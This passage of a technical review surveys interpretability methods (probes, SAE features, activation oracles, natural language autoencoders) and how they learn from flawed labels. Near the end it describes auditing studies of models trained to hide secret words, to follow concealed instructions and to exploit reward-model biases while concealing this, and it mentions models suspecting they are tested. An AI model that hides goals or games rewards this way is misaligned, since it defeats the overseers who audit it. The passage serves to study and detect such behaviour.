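The reconstruction reward then removed text that was the same for every activation and extra words that added no information. It kept false claims that varied with the activation, because they carried information about it. This also explains why a planted opinion disappeared while the format of Claude's labels survives in finished NLAs. The format reserves the last paragraph for the final token, which is the most useful part for reconstruction.

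When the warm start uses false labels, the penalty for drifting from the warm-started model adds to the problem by favouring false descriptions. To remove them, training needs a reward that depends on whether a claim is true, such as the one Bazzani and Mossing added. The verbalizer must also sometimes write true claims.

The natural errors in auto-interp labels are more like the false statements than like the Carthage sentence. If a teacher calls every contrast feature "technical terms", the label is wrong but still gives some information about which feature it belongs to. None of these experiments planted such an error in SAE labels. Researchers could test this by giving a known group of features the same wrong topic, training a student by imitation alone, and counting how often it gives that topic to new features of the same kind. Repeating the test with a tenth, a third and two thirds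 of the group mislabelled would show whether correctly labelled neighbours keep the student from learning the error, as the theory of label correction predicts.

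## Probes as teachers and as students

A linear probe outputs a single number instead of a description, so it is easier to find out what the probe has learned from its labels. Researchers have trained probes on labels written by language models. They have also used trained probes as teachers by asking language models to report a probe's output on the models' own activations.

### Fitting a probe

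To fit a linear probe, a researcher runs the target model on texts with known labels, say positive and negative reviews, and records the activation h at one layer for each text. The probe then computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here p is the probability that the review is positive, w contains the learned weights, and b is a constant. The function σ, which also appears in the DPO loss, turns any number into a probability. For example, if w·h + b is 2, p is 0.88. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. Difference in means, an even simpler method, sets w to the average activation for positive reviews minus the average for negative ones.

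A common measure of a probe's accuracy is the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. A probe that gets less than 0.5 ranks most positive-negative pairs in the wrong order.

A high probe score does not show that the model uses the property, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) found that the direction that decoded a property best was not the one that most influenced the output. They mirrored activations along a probe's direction, which reverses the probe's reading, and checked whether the target model's answers changed. Difference-in-means directions affected the answers much more than logistic regression directions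 did, although the difference-in-means probes had a relatively low AUROC on data like their training data.

### Random labels as a control

A probe with many weights can also memorize answers instead of finding the property in the activation. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, and the word kept that tag wherever it occurred. Grammar doesn't determine these random tags, so a probe has to memorize them word by word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

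| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the second learns random tags nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Reducing the probe's hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered its accuracy and made it far more selective.

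Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may simply reflect that individual words are easier to recognize there.

Control tasks have a weakness. A probe needs to recognize a word to look up its random tag, so its control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method for a similar reason. Its prompting-based probe got 74.48% of random tags right, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

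A control also has to test for the specific shortcut researchers suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. On average, the real probes' AUROC was 0.284 higher than the control's in a Llama model and 0.263 higher in a Qwen model, so they had learned more than the position.

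### Probes that track the wrong property

Random labels do not reveal a cue in the activations that is unrelated to the property of interest. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found such a cue in a dataset for distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from human writing. A single SAE feature that responds mainly to punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82. The dataset's ChatGPT texts more often end with a period, and its human texts with a space. When the researchers ran an ordinary logistic regression probe on other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation, which showed that it had learned the same cue.

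Truth probes have similar problems. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. But one trained on what the paper calls "expectation-inverted" lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests truth probes on rewordings that keep a statement's meaning, and attributes the probes' success partly to superficial resemblance.

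*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested earlier probes on role-play in which the model adopts a persona that contradicts the facts. Most scored between 0.86 and 0.94 in a first test. In a harder test, truthful and dishonest answers came with the same persona instructions, so a probe could not rely on the instructions alone. One probe for Gemma 4 scored 0.171 on this test, although it had passed three separate tests for misleading cues almost perfectly. The paper suggests that some earlier probes track related properties, such as whether the model is following its instructions. A new probe, trained to avoid these correlations, scored at least 0.900 on all three models tested.

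A score of 0.171 means that the probe usually ranks a lie as more truthful than a true answer, so the activations must still contain information about which is which. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) attributes such failures to the choice of training data. When a model answers truthfully in every training example, "this is true" and "this is the answer the model was supposed to give" have the same labels, and a probe can learn either. Training on contexts where the two differ removes the ambiguity. Similarly, in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, training on all types of data at once worked well on every dataset.

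Probes that detect harmful requests also lose accuracy on new data. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), four probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931 on prompts from the dataset they were trained on, and between 0.669 and 0.840 on prompts written by other people. A classifier that used only the words of the prompt fell from 0.728 to 0.640, so in the worst case the probes lost most of their lead over it. At their default threshold, the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

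Comparing a probe with a simple baseline can show that the probe adds nothing. In all 20 runs of one evaluation in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two probes scored below a rule based only on length.

### Learning from a language model's labels

A probe trained on another model's labels can learn the labels' errors as well as misleading cues in the texts. Researchers need test labels from a third source to find out whether the probe is more accurate than the labeller, and many studies lack them.

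*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used GPT-4o to write training examples and label evaluation data. The researchers checked some of these labels by hand and usually agreed with them, so the evaluation is probably sound overall. However, a probe would lose points for correctly classifying an example that GPT-4o had mislabelled.

*Knowing Before Saying* (2025) comes closer to a fair test. Its probes for Llama-3.1-8B learned from GPT-4o mini's labels, and people labelled the test set. GPT-4o mini agreed with the human labels on 90.9% to 94.8% of cases, depending on the dataset. But the probes predict whether a chain of reasoning will succeed before it is complete, while GPT-4o mini judges the finished answer, so a probe that does worse may have too little information.

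The clearest comparison uses a fine-tuned language model instead of a probe. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Mistral-7B on several sets of labels to detect answers that a source document does not support. They tested every version on labels from several human annotators.

| Training labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy | F1 |
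|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | 72.7% | 0.663 |
| Human majority with random flips | 15% | 73.2% | 0.631 |
| One or more dissenting annotators' labels mixed in | 15% | 69.8% | 0.638 |
| Randomly chosen dissenting labels mixed in | 15% | 68.4% | 0.632 |
| Language-model judge | 25% | 70.1% | 0.643 |

The judge was right in 74.9% of cases, so the student was 4.8 points less accurate than its teacher. Even with the human labels, the student was still 2.2 points less accurate, so nearly half of the shortfall comes from its own limits.

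Random label flips did not lower the student's accuracy, but the same number of human mistakes did, as the theory of random and systematic errors predicts. The F1 scores show no such difference, though, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the type of error had no significant effect. Accuracy is also the less reliable measure here, because they set the student's threshold to maximize F1.

Their evaluation also shows that testing against the teacher's labels is misleading. A second version of the judge, with a few examples added to its prompt, agreed with the original judge's labels in 93.0% of cases but with the human labels in only 73.8%. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) reports that labels from a language-model judge give probes the highest AUROC among several automatic labelling methods, and recommends them because they capture meaning better than word overlap does. But a high AUROC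 against automatic labels could also mean that the labels are easy to predict.

### A probe that imitates a slower tool

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to imitate another method of detecting invented answers. The teacher, semantic entropy, asks the target model the same question ten times and groups the answers by meaning. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the score is

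H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Ten answers that all mean "Paris" give a score of 0. Five answers of "Naples", three of "Rome" and two of "Berlin" give 1.03, a sign that the model is guessing. The probe learns to predict whether this score is high or low using the activation for a single answer, or even the activation just before the model starts to answer. The model then no longer has to generate extra answers.

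The probes did not match semantic entropy at detecting wrong answers, but they did better on new tasks than probes trained on whether the answers were correct. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from a model's activations because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it. Training a probe to imitate an imperfect tool can therefore work better than training it on correctness labels if the probe has to handle new kinds of questions.

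The probe is likely to inherit one of its teacher's weaknesses. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, semantic entropy is 0, so the probe is trained to predict that the model is certain.

Other studies gave probes better labels. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had their labeller search the web, so the labels could draw on evidence from outside the models. In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), a probe trained on 3,349 human labels was 4.9 points more accurate than the judge model's own verdicts on 590 new cases. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) found that, in several models, a linear readout matched human ratings of search results better than the model's written ratings did. These results suggest that language models can contain better information than they express. But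 the last two studies relied on human labels, so they do not show that a probe trained on a model's own flawed verdicts could recover the same information.

### Target models that make systematic errors

Mallen and colleagues built models in which they could separate the truth from the model's answer. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve tasks, producing 96 models that answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make a particular mistake when it contains Bob. In the addition task, for instance, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. Given 23 + 45 = 78, the model should answer "false" for Alice and "true" for Bob.

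The researchers trained probes on Alice's examples with correct labels, then tested them on Bob's. In Alice's examples, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could learn to predict either. On Bob's examples, the best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between a probe that had learned Bob's errors and one that had learned the truth. The same method recovered 75% when trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's examples and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

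Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore choose the earliest layer at which a probe achieves at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over guessing on familiar data. If the best AUROC is 0.90, for example, the chosen layer must reach at least 0.88. For Mistral 7B, varying the style and wording of the prompts reduced the average recovery in the harder test from 63% to 41%.

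These probes recovered the truth after training on correct labels. When the researchers instead trained probes on Bob's examples with Bob's labels, the probes did not switch to the model's correct answers on Alice's examples. They had learned Bob's mistakes rather than a general rule for predicting the model's output. This agrees with the earlier experiment by Burns and colleagues in which linear probes copied the systematic errors of a restricted teacher.

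A probe trained with correct labels on the activations from Bob's examples recovered 98% of the gap, so those activations still contained the truth. Wrong labels did not train the probe to find it.

Methods that need few or no labels only partly solved the problem. One of them searches for a direction in which a statement and its negation get opposite answers. It rarely followed the model's output, but it recovered just 54% of the gap in the harder test. When it was trained on all examples, including Bob's, this fell to 15%.

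Mallen and colleagues also point out a harder case, in which a model always uses a flawed method that happens to give the right answer whenever people can check it. A probe trained on those checkable examples could learn to read the flawed method's answer, and nobody would have correct labels for the examples where that answer is wrong.

### Reporting a probe's reading

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues used the probe as the teacher. They fitted logistic regression probes to tell moral from immoral behaviour in short first-person descriptions, then converted each sentence's position along the probe's direction into a label of 0 or 1. A language model received a series of sentences with these labels in its prompt and had to predict the label of a new sentence. Its weights stayed the same.

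Llama-3.1-8B improved quickly as the number of examples grew, then levelled off. The researchers also tried principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Most of these components have no clear meaning. The model reported them less accurately, but did better on those that account for more of the variation. Its accuracy was well below the theoretical upper limit for an observer with full access to the activations.

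Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity. A simpler explanation for the morality results is that the model reads the sentence and judges whether the behaviour is moral, which would usually give the right label without any monitoring. The researchers do not claim that the experiment reveals abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples.

Even a report that matched the probe perfectly would be only as accurate as the probe. A model that judged morality perfectly would disagree with the probe wherever the probe is wrong, and the experiment would count those answers as errors.

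A correct report establishes where the activation lies along the chosen direction, which researchers can verify exactly. Whether the direction is named correctly is a separate question. If the probe meant to detect ChatGPT's writing actually tracks final punctuation, a model's reports of the probe's reading can all be correct and still give no information about who wrote the text.

Training a model to give such reports does not remove this problem and may encourage shortcuts. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) fine-tunes models to report a given neuron's activation at a given word. It uses the term *causal bypass* for reports that may not come from the activation at all, as could happen if a model learned which words usually activate the neuron.

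Researchers can avoid relying on a probe by changing the model's activations. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) adds a vector to the activations for one of ten sentences, chosen at random, and trains the model to say which one. The researchers know the answer because they chose the sentence, and the model can't infer it from the text.

A probe can still be a useful check in such experiments. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a linear probe detected the researchers' interventions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 95.8% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. If the model fails to report an intervention there, the reason is not that its activations lack the information.

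### Probes built on SAE features

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether one interpretability tool improves when it builds on another. Their probes took the strengths of SAE features as input instead of the raw activation. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They hoped that the SAE's ready-made concepts would help when training data was scarce or unreliable.

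Kantamneni and colleagues evaluated SAE probes alongside five kinds of ordinary probe on 113 datasets. As in a real choice of method, they picked whichever probe did best on validation data, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final result. With plentiful data, they picked an SAE probe on 14 datasets, but the average test score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also did not help on average when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. When they flipped training labels at random, they again found no advantage over plain logistic regression.

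An earlier study reported a small advantage for SAE probes, and the choice of baseline may explain it. When the SAE probe could combine information from every token, it beat the ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of 60 datasets. When the ordinary probes could also combine tokens, the share fell to 8.7%.

SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test data changed. For example, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A probe that receives only SAE features cannot recover information that those features leave out.

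The researchers then added language models as a third tool to describe the features and rank them by relevance, and removed those that looked irrelevant. On two of three tasks, this raised the AUROC on changed data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the change in data had lowered it. The descriptions could also be wrong. One feature detected Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

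SAE features did better on one set of natural labelling errors. The CoLA dataset marks sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of its labels. Kantamneni and colleagues trained three probes on the original labels and tested them against the vote. On the disputed sentences, the probe with a single SAE feature, which had the least capacity to fit the wrong labels, agreed with the vote most often, followed by one with 128 features and then logistic regression.

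However, all three probes were about as accurate overall as the original labels. If the single-feature probe corrected half of the disputed labels, for instance, it gained 12.5 percentage points there and must have lost about as many by misjudging one in six of the other sentences. The vote is also an imperfect reference. Native speakers disagreed with only 13% of the labels in an earlier check, so some of the apparent corrections may be mistakes that the probe shares with the three language models.

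## Trials on tasks the teacher never covered

New SAE features are a weak test for blind spots, because the teacher could have labelled them the same way it labelled the training features. A harder test is to ask a student about something its training labels never described, such as a whole activation, an unstated step in the target model's reasoning, or a secret that the target model learned during fine-tuning.

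### From single features to whole activations

Li and colleagues trained their students on SAE features alone, then gave them complete activations that Llama-3.1-8B had computed on web text. A complete activation usually combines many features, and nobody had labelled these combinations. In another test, the students received the difference between two activations, such as those from a sentence about Paris and the same sentence with Paris changed to Rome.

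The researchers again scored the descriptions by simulation. A description scores well if it helps the simulator predict which tokens' activations point in the same direction as the described vector.

| Source of the description | New SAE features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student built from Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Student built from Llama-3.1-70B | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
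| Student built from Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Label of the most similar feature, same layer | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |
| Label of the most similar feature, any layer | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of five | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The student built from Llama-3.1-8B did better than both the untrained model and label copying. It beat the better of the two copied labels by 11.4 points on features, 9.0 on whole activations and 3.4 on differences.

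The other two students did as well or nearly as well on new features, but both did worse than the untrained Llama on whole activations. Both rely on a learned mapping from Llama-3.1-8B's activations to their own format. Li and colleagues had first fitted the 70-billion-parameter model's mapping to real activations, and without this step the model scored only 12.6. A mapping learned from SAE directions alone seems to work poorly on other vectors, so a good score on new features does not guarantee that a student will transfer.

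This result extends the teacher's coverage to whole activations, but the auto-interp pipeline could also have collected and summarized texts for them if someone had run the computation. The student still describes which texts activate a vector, as its teacher does. The test doesn't measure whether the student can report what the vector makes the model write, which the teacher's descriptions leave out.

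### The unspoken step in a two-step question

Llama-3.1-8B completes the sentence "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens". To work this out in steps, it would first have to identify Plato, whose name appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Pepper and colleagues tested whether their adapters could find such intermediate names in the model's activations.

The researchers chose 500 questions that the model answered correctly without writing out any reasoning, and for which it could also give the intermediate name when asked directly. They inserted the activation from every layer and token of each question into their word-definition prompt and generated ten descriptions per activation. They counted a question as a success if any description contained the intermediate name.

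| Method | Questions with the name found |
|---|---|
| Adapter trained on Wikipedia topics | 91.0% |
| Linear probes, one per layer | 85.6% |
| Adapter trained on SAE labels | 66.4% |
| No training | 56.4% |

The best adapter learned from labeled prompts rather than from another interpretability tool. Each training vector was the activation on a prompt of the form "Tell me about" followed by a topic, minus the average activation over all topics. The label described the topic, which the researchers knew because they had written the prompt.

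The adapter trained on auto-interp labels gained only 10 points over the untrained model. Pepper and colleagues read some of its descriptions and found that they often just named or described the current token, even in later layers. Many SAE features respond to a particular token, and their labels describe that token, so the adapter had learned to do the same. This is nearly direct evidence that the adapter inherited a blind spot from its training labels.

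Another explanation, which Pepper and colleagues suggest, is that the better adapter had been trained on a more similar task, since finding Plato resembles naming a Wikipedia topic. In a test on new Wikipedia topics, they compared each description with about 50,000 topics. The correct topic was the closest match for 79.4% of descriptions from a scale-and-bias adapter trained on topics, 8.7% of those from the same kind of adapter trained on SAE labels, and 1.3% of those produced without training.

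The 91.0% figure also makes the method look more practical than it is. If the sentence about *The Republic* has 13 tokens, ten attempts at each token in each of 32 layers produce 4,160 descriptions, and only one has to mention Plato for the method to succeed. On questions where both the untrained model and the topic adapter succeeded, the right name appeared in 4.26% of the adapter's descriptions and 0.38% of the untrained model's. Someone who did not already know the answer would have to pick it out from many others.

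The name "Plato" could also come from the describing model's own knowledge. The target model itself writes the description, and the researchers kept only questions for which it knew the intermediate name, so it could write "Plato" from an activation that contained only the book's title. The result therefore doesn't prove that the model had identified Plato while it was answering.

### Labels from known facts

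An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about activations inserted into its prompt. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for three open models and for Claude Haiku 3.5. Each oracle started as a copy of the model whose activations it would read. Oracles are a useful comparison because their training answers come mostly from the text that the activations came from, so they don't learn to copy another interpretability tool's mistakes.

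| Training task | Examples | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a system prompt (a chatbot's standing instructions) | 64,000 | The system prompt |
| Yes-or-no questions, for instance about sentiment or verb tense | 336,000 | Seven existing datasets |
| Predicting the text before or after the activations | 600,000 | The text itself |

In the versions for open models, the prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the activation to be explained, the oracle continues its computation with

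h′ = h + c‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. Karvonen and colleagues set c to 1, so the inserted vector always has the same length as the activation it is added to. The same oracle can then read single activations, long sequences and differences between activations without adjustment.

### Secrets and invented biographies

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on fine-tuned copies of the target models, although the oracles had never received activations from a fine-tuned model. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. The researchers asked the model for its secret word, inserted the resulting activations into the oracle's prompt and asked the oracle for the word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals.

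In a second test, a version of Llama-3.3-70B followed an encoded instruction that it had learned not to reveal. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracle also beat the other internal methods in a third test, where the secret was the user's gender. The best method without access to the internals was to have the model complete a user message that begins with words like "The secret is". The oracle beat this method on only two of the three tasks.

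The secret-word test avoids the main weakness of the Plato test. The oracle's weights come from the original Gemma, which never learned the secret word, so a correct answer has to come from the activations unless it is a lucky guess. The test with the encoded instruction gives weaker evidence because the instruction was part of the prompt.

The researchers also repeated the test that used shuffled facts about fictional people, which an earlier verbalizer had mostly answered from its prior associations. They fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people and gave the oracle the activations for a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". For the open models, the oracle named the right food, sport or other attribute about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.

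It is hard to tell how much better an oracle could do here. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions on the same facts, where guessing would score 50%. If a model can use a fact only when the question is asked in a certain way, the fact may not be in the activations for the person's name.

In another test, the oracle received the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. An auditing agent could usually identify the subject of the advice, such as finance, from the oracle's answers. The agent's average grade was 2 out of 5, about the same as with an existing tool that needs tuning for each task. Most of these models gave bad advice only on the subject they had been trained on, so a higher grade may not have been possible.

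### More varied training data

An oracle trained only on questions about system prompts roughly matched the best earlier internal methods on the three secrets. Adding the other two kinds of data usually improved it. Karvonen and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and task, and the full mixture was best in ten and within the margin of error of the best in the other two. For Claude, the extra data made no measurable difference on the invented biographies.

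The full mixture is also larger, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison on Qwen3-8B. They trained one oracle on 400,000 questions and answers, and another on 400,000 examples, 60% of which were predictions of nearby text. The second did better on most tests despite training on far fewer questions and answers. An oracle trained on the full million examples did best overall, so both variety and quantity helped.

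The researchers also tried adding labels from an interpretability tool to the mixture. They had a language model describe features from three SAEs for Qwen3-8B and kept the roughly 45,000 descriptions with a detection score above 80%. They used these to make 180,000 yes-or-no questions. In a separate task, the oracle had to produce the texts that activated a feature most strongly.

Accuracy rose modestly on some classification tasks, but it barely improved on the audits and sometimes fell slightly. The oracle became much better at describing SAE features, though not better than the GPT-5 mini descriptions used as the baseline. Pepper and colleagues' adapters did beat their labels, but Karvonen and colleagues had thrown out the weakest labels before training, which left fewer mistakes to correct. Karvonen and colleagues dropped the SAE data, partly because the descriptions had cost about $1,000.

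### Vague answers, inventions and text inversion

Activation oracles soon turned out to be hard to use. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a March 2026 critique that identified three problems, including that oracles often give answers too vague to be proven wrong and that they invent details. Karvonen and colleagues had already warned that their oracles frequently guess, because their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty.

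The third problem is *text inversion*. An oracle can infer the nearby text from an activation and then answer from that text, as any reader could. If a model has just written about modular arithmetic and the oracle answers that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, the answer may be right without revealing anything about the model's uncertainty. Training gives oracles practice at inferring text, since 60% of their training examples consist of predicting nearby text.

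A correct answer is evidence about a blind spot only if the answer can't be inferred from the text. One control gives the oracle activations from the same words preceded by different passages. If the oracle's answer doesn't change when it should, the oracle is probably relying on the words. Another control puts the same question to a model that is given only the text.

The critique found that oracles were close to guessing at detecting sycophancy, where a model adjusts its answer to please the user, but this may have been too harsh. In Bauer and colleagues' version of the test, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time but had an AUROC of 0.83. It answered "no" to almost everything, yet tended to give "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct. The activations therefore supplied useful information that accuracy did not reflect.

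The original oracle also did better with more activations. When asked why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its reasoning, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With about 20, it matched Qwen3-8B answering from the full text, and with 50 it did better. This is some evidence against text inversion, but the oracle had been trained to answer questions and Qwen3-8B had not been trained for this purpose. A fairer comparison would be with a model that had the same training but received text instead of activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once and found similar performance, though they do not consider a single early run strong evidence.

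### The improved oracles of June 2026

Bauer and colleagues suspected that the old system-prompt questions encouraged vague answers. Many of the correct answers are hard to recover from activations, so an oracle trained on them learns to guess. The team replaced these questions with ones written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which splits a model's chain of reasoning in two and asks about the second part. Each question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that text.

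The researchers also took activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, predicted nearby text in the target model's own writing instead of web pages, and doubled the constant c in the insertion formula. They measured the effect of these changes with AObench, eleven tests that they designed to be harder to pass by text inversion. Its score is adjusted for guessing.

| Version of the oracle | AObench score |
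|---|---|
| Original method | 0.244 |
| Only the text for prediction changed | 0.274 |
| Only the questions changed | 0.310 |
| All changes | 0.435 |

Better questions made the largest single difference. With all the changes, the score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. A combined score for avoiding made-up claims rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, after an initial drop that the researchers attribute to the new questions. An oracle that makes more specific claims has more chances to be wrong. Answers also changed more when the same words followed a different passage, so the new oracles rely more on information specific to the activation.

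Bauer and colleagues still call the capability gain marginal and say that the oracles still often invent details. Oracles they trained for narrow tasks consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. The advantage of an oracle is therefore that it can be asked open-ended questions for which nobody has trained a probe.

Asking the same question several times helps users decide which answers to trust. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. At least eight of ten answers agreed in only 19.4% of cases, but 94.3% of those answers were right. As with semantic entropy, this method misses mistakes that recur in every answer.

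### Descriptions without a question

The wording of a question can suggest an answer. For example, an oracle asked whether a model represents its user as Russian can answer "yes" just because the question mentions it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this problem because it describes an activation without being given a specific question.

The researchers' example is an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case it replied in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions had mentioned Russian well before the reply began and before the user's message mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the reply had not. No one had thought to ask about the user's native language, so a tool that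 only answers questions would probably have missed the clue.

They also turned NLAs into oracles by training them on questions about system prompts. These oracles did better than oracles with no earlier training on activations, but oracles first trained to predict preceding text were often about as good and took fewer resources to make. Rewording a question could change the scores by about 10%. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a fabricated explanation about memorable brand names.

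NLAs can also report that a model suspects it is being tested, even if the model never mentions it. According to Anthropic, the descriptions contained this suspicion on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can check such a report directly, and an attentive reader might guess from the text alone that it is a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed Claude's activations to see whether the descriptions would change too. The descriptions mentioned testing more often when the researchers added a vector associated with being tested, and less often when they subtracted it. This suggests that the reports respond to the activations, but it doesn't make 26% a reliable estimate of how often Claude has the suspicion.

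### A hidden motive that the SAE missed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues directly compared an NLA with an SAE in an auditing experiment. They audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study. The study lists 52 biases of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. One is a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

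An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of Haiku's odd habits. It usually failed, but it succeeded several times as often with an NLA as without one. It could not search Haiku's training data in either case. In a typical success, it got Haiku to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply and found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models.

An SAE for the same layer did not help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but apparently none for reward model biases in general. Both the SAE and the NLA had been trained on ordinary text without the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount an earlier study in which agents succeeded with an SAE whose training data included those documents and failed with one whose data did not.

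This is to be expected, because a concept that is rare or absent in an SAE's training text may never get its own direction. Auto-interp can label only the directions that exist, so the concept would be missing from its labels and from the training set of a student that learns from them, even if the labels were better.

The NLA provides the clearest case of a student reporting something that its teacher's labels had left out. Claude, its first teacher, wrote the warm-start labels after reading ordinary text, so they could not have described Haiku's hidden motive. The NLA still reported the motive, and generally mentioned it more often as reinforcement learning progressed.

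But the NLA had an advantage over the SAE. Its verbalizer started as a copy of the audited Haiku, so its weights already contained what Haiku had learned about the Oxford study. Some of its descriptions even named the study. The verbalizer may have decoded the name from the activation, or it may have detected only a hint of reward models there and filled in the rest from its weights. The secret-word oracles had no such knowledge in their weights.

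The difference between layers suggests that the activation did matter. NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea of reward-model bias, and earlier research had likewise found features for that idea only at earlier layers. The layer should have made less difference if the verbalizer had only been repeating knowledge stored in its weights. A cleaner test would start the verbalizer from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 and have it read the audited model's activations. In a real audit, the developer could start the verbalizer from a copy of the suspect model, so the advantage of doing so would be legitimate.

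The NLA helped the agent find the common cause of Haiku's odd habits, but not significantly more of the habits themselves. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which included the invented documents, often found those documents almost immediately and gained nothing from the NLA. The researchers had extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, after finding that the old rules undervalued it. Anthropic describes the experiment as a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.
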